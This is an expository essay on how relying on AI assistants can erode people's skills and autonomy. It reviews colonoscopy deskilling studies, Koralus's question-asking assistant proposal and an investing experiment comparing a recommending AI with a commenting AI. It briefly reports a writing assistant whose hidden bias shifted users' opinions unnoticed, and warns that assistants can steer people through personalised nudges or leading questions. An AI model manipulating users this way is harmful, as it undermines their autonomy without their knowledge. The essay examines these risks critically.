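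### Competence and values within one domain

The philosophical accounts mostly describe a whole person, but someone can govern herself well in one part of life and badly in another. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) therefore analyses autonomy within a particular domain, such as diagnosis or investing, and divides it into two parts: skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, and authentic values, which are values a person has formed without distortion or illegitimate influence.

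AI can weaken competence immediately because it often fails without warning. A wrong answer from an AI system usually looks just like a right one, so users can't tell when to stop relying on it and think for themselves. By contrast, someone using a broken shovel can see and feel the damage, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's movement has spoiled a scan. Over time, AI users may also lose the knowledge they would need to catch a mistake, or the confidence to act on what they know.

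Buijsman and colleagues argue that a person must at least be able to notice when one of her values has changed, because otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment in which a writing assistant was biased for or against social media. People who used it tended to adopt the view it was biased toward, even when asked afterwards for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. A shift in opinion about social media is a much smaller change than coming to want a different career, but the experiment shows that people can be influenced without noticing.

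Buijsman and colleagues don't think every loss of competence is bad. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators are reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. An assistant's advice about a pension is not as reliable, and its serious errors are harder to spot, so losing the ability to judge that advice is worse than losing the ability to do long division.

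They recommend giving the person and the AI separate work instead of making the person supervise the AI. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient had further tests. This arrangement detected more cancers, and the radiologist still got practice reading scans. Nora could do something similar by writing down her own choice before she reads the assistant's, then looking into the decision further only if the two differ.

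### Evidence of lost skill

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software, and counted how often they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for 1,443 examinations done *without* AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

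The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have been healthier, or something else at the centres may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

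A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
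|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, neither group differed significantly from how it had started. (The 36.3% looks like an improvement, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers took into account which doctor did each examination. The doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later examinations.)

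This result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of roughly 5 points. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the experience they were still gaining could hide a loss of skill. The Polish centres were using AI for other patients during the later examinations, so their doctors may have become less attentive whenever the software was off, without losing any ability. On the present evidence, AI might weaken skills within months, but it doesn't always do so.

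The colonoscopy results are also hard to apply to Iris because the doctors practised the same skill hundreds of times, whereas she will choose a career only a few times in her life. The skills she might lose are also more general, such as noticing that she is unhappy or living with a difficult question for a week. She would normally practise them on smaller decisions, the ones people hand over most readily.

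Assistance may also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Buijsman and colleagues describe students who gave one another better feedback when an AI tool prompted them. When the researchers removed the tool, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. A 19-year-old who has never chosen a flat, a bank or a doctor without an assistant has no earlier skill to fall back on.

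### Assistants that ask questions

Refusing to use AI has drawbacks too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that modern life presents more decisions than people can handle, so those who face them without help may lose agency, the ability to act effectively. It also warns that people who let a system frame every choice may lose autonomy and end up with "autocomplete for life".

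Nudging users doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that the nudge's designer knows which option is better. AI could tailor nudges to each person, but Koralus points out that this would make them harder to challenge. People can argue publicly about a warning label on a fizzy drink because everyone sees the same one, but when assistants steer each person differently, nobody else sees what they are doing.

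Koralus proposes that assistants should work more like philosophy tutors. A good tutor makes sure students consider the important questions about a subject, but doesn't try to convert them to her own view. If a tutor's question changes a student's mind, the new view is still his own. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning), in which a person's judgement wouldn't change under an appropriate range of further questions.

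For example, someone in a hurry usually uses an app to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. She would make the same choice if she thought about it for an hour. Then the app shows a large banner with what is most popular today, and she orders that because she is afraid of missing out. She still has all her options, but the banner has led her to a choice she wouldn't make if she thought it over.

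The example also shows how someone can act autonomously without checking everything. She doesn't need to deliberate over every dinner, as long as her usual choice would hold up under the questions and she responds to them when they arise. Even Iris could meet this standard in some areas if she had set up her assistant carefully, but she would fail it if she ignored a good question.

An assistant can also steer with questions, such as "Have you thought about how lonely you'd be?" or "Wouldn't you regret staying?" Koralus acknowledges this and says the system must itself aim at the truth, but a user can't easily verify that it does. There is also little evidence that questions alone improve decisions. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, the assistant that encouraged reflection didn't significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, but the ordinary assistant did.

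### Comments on a user's own plan

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared recommendations with a form of help closer to what Koralus has in mind. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Participants chose among 31 funds, first without help and then with each of two assistants based on GPT-4o, in random order. RecommendAI told them which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI made them write down their plan and their reasons, then inserted comments into their text. When one participant planned to buy only one of two biotechnology funds, a comment from ExtendAI asked why he didn't diversify, since the funds had different focuses.

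| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Trades influenced by the AI | 45% | 23% |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the results | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |

The "influenced" figure for RecommendAI counts trades it had suggested, but the figure for ExtendAI counts trades that weren't in the plan participants gave it. With ExtendAI, participants spread their money slightly better across countries, though not across sectors, and made fewer trades. Their confidence also matched their later satisfaction better. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, adds that people seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions with ExtendAI and tended to blame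 the AI for bad results with RecommendAI.

With 21 participants and a lot of variation between them, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Reicherts and colleagues didn't test them for statistical significance. Participants also spent twice as long with ExtendAI, almost half of it writing. Writing down their reasons might have helped just as much without the AI's comments, but the experiment had no group that only wrote.

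Participants split almost evenly, with 11 preferring RecommendAI and 10 ExtendAI. One admitted to following RecommendAI without much thought. Another complained that ExtendAI was stuck in her way of doing things, which is a drawback if her way is bad. Some had looked mainly for comments that confirmed their plans. A user could reduce this problem by writing her plan first, asking for comments on it, and only then asking what the assistant would do instead.

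### Four tests of whether she still decides

A user who follows nearly all of an assistant's advice can ask herself four questions about each area of her life. The answers may differ between areas, and a bad answer about restaurants matters less than a bad answer about jobs.

A user can test whether she would notice and reject bad advice by asking a friend to pass on ten of the assistant's recommendations about small matters, after secretly reversing two of them. Nora would probably question at least one, while Iris would follow all ten. This tests only whether Nora can catch clear mistakes, so for a lease or an operation she should also ask someone who knows the subject.

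A user who usually follows an assistant's advice should still be able to explain her choice to a person it affects, without opening the app. If the choice concerns a tax return, it is enough to say that the assistant's last three returns matched her accountant's. If she is moving away from her sister, she needs a reason that concerns the move itself, such as wanting to train apprentices.

*Could she stop?* She might try making decisions in one area without the assistant for two weeks. Active ChatGPT users in the experiment on loneliness gave up all AI use for that long. She should also check whether she can take her records elsewhere and whether she still has someone else to ask. If she can't stop, her approval of continuing doesn't help much.

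When a user usually follows an assistant's advice, her autonomy depends partly on whether she chose which matters to hand over. Nora decided that the assistant could choose her insurance and her train times but not her job. Iris never decided what it should settle. She began by asking it for recipes, and a year later she was asking whether to spend Christmas with her sister. Iris can still decide now by reading through last year's questions and picking out the ones she would rather have answered herself.
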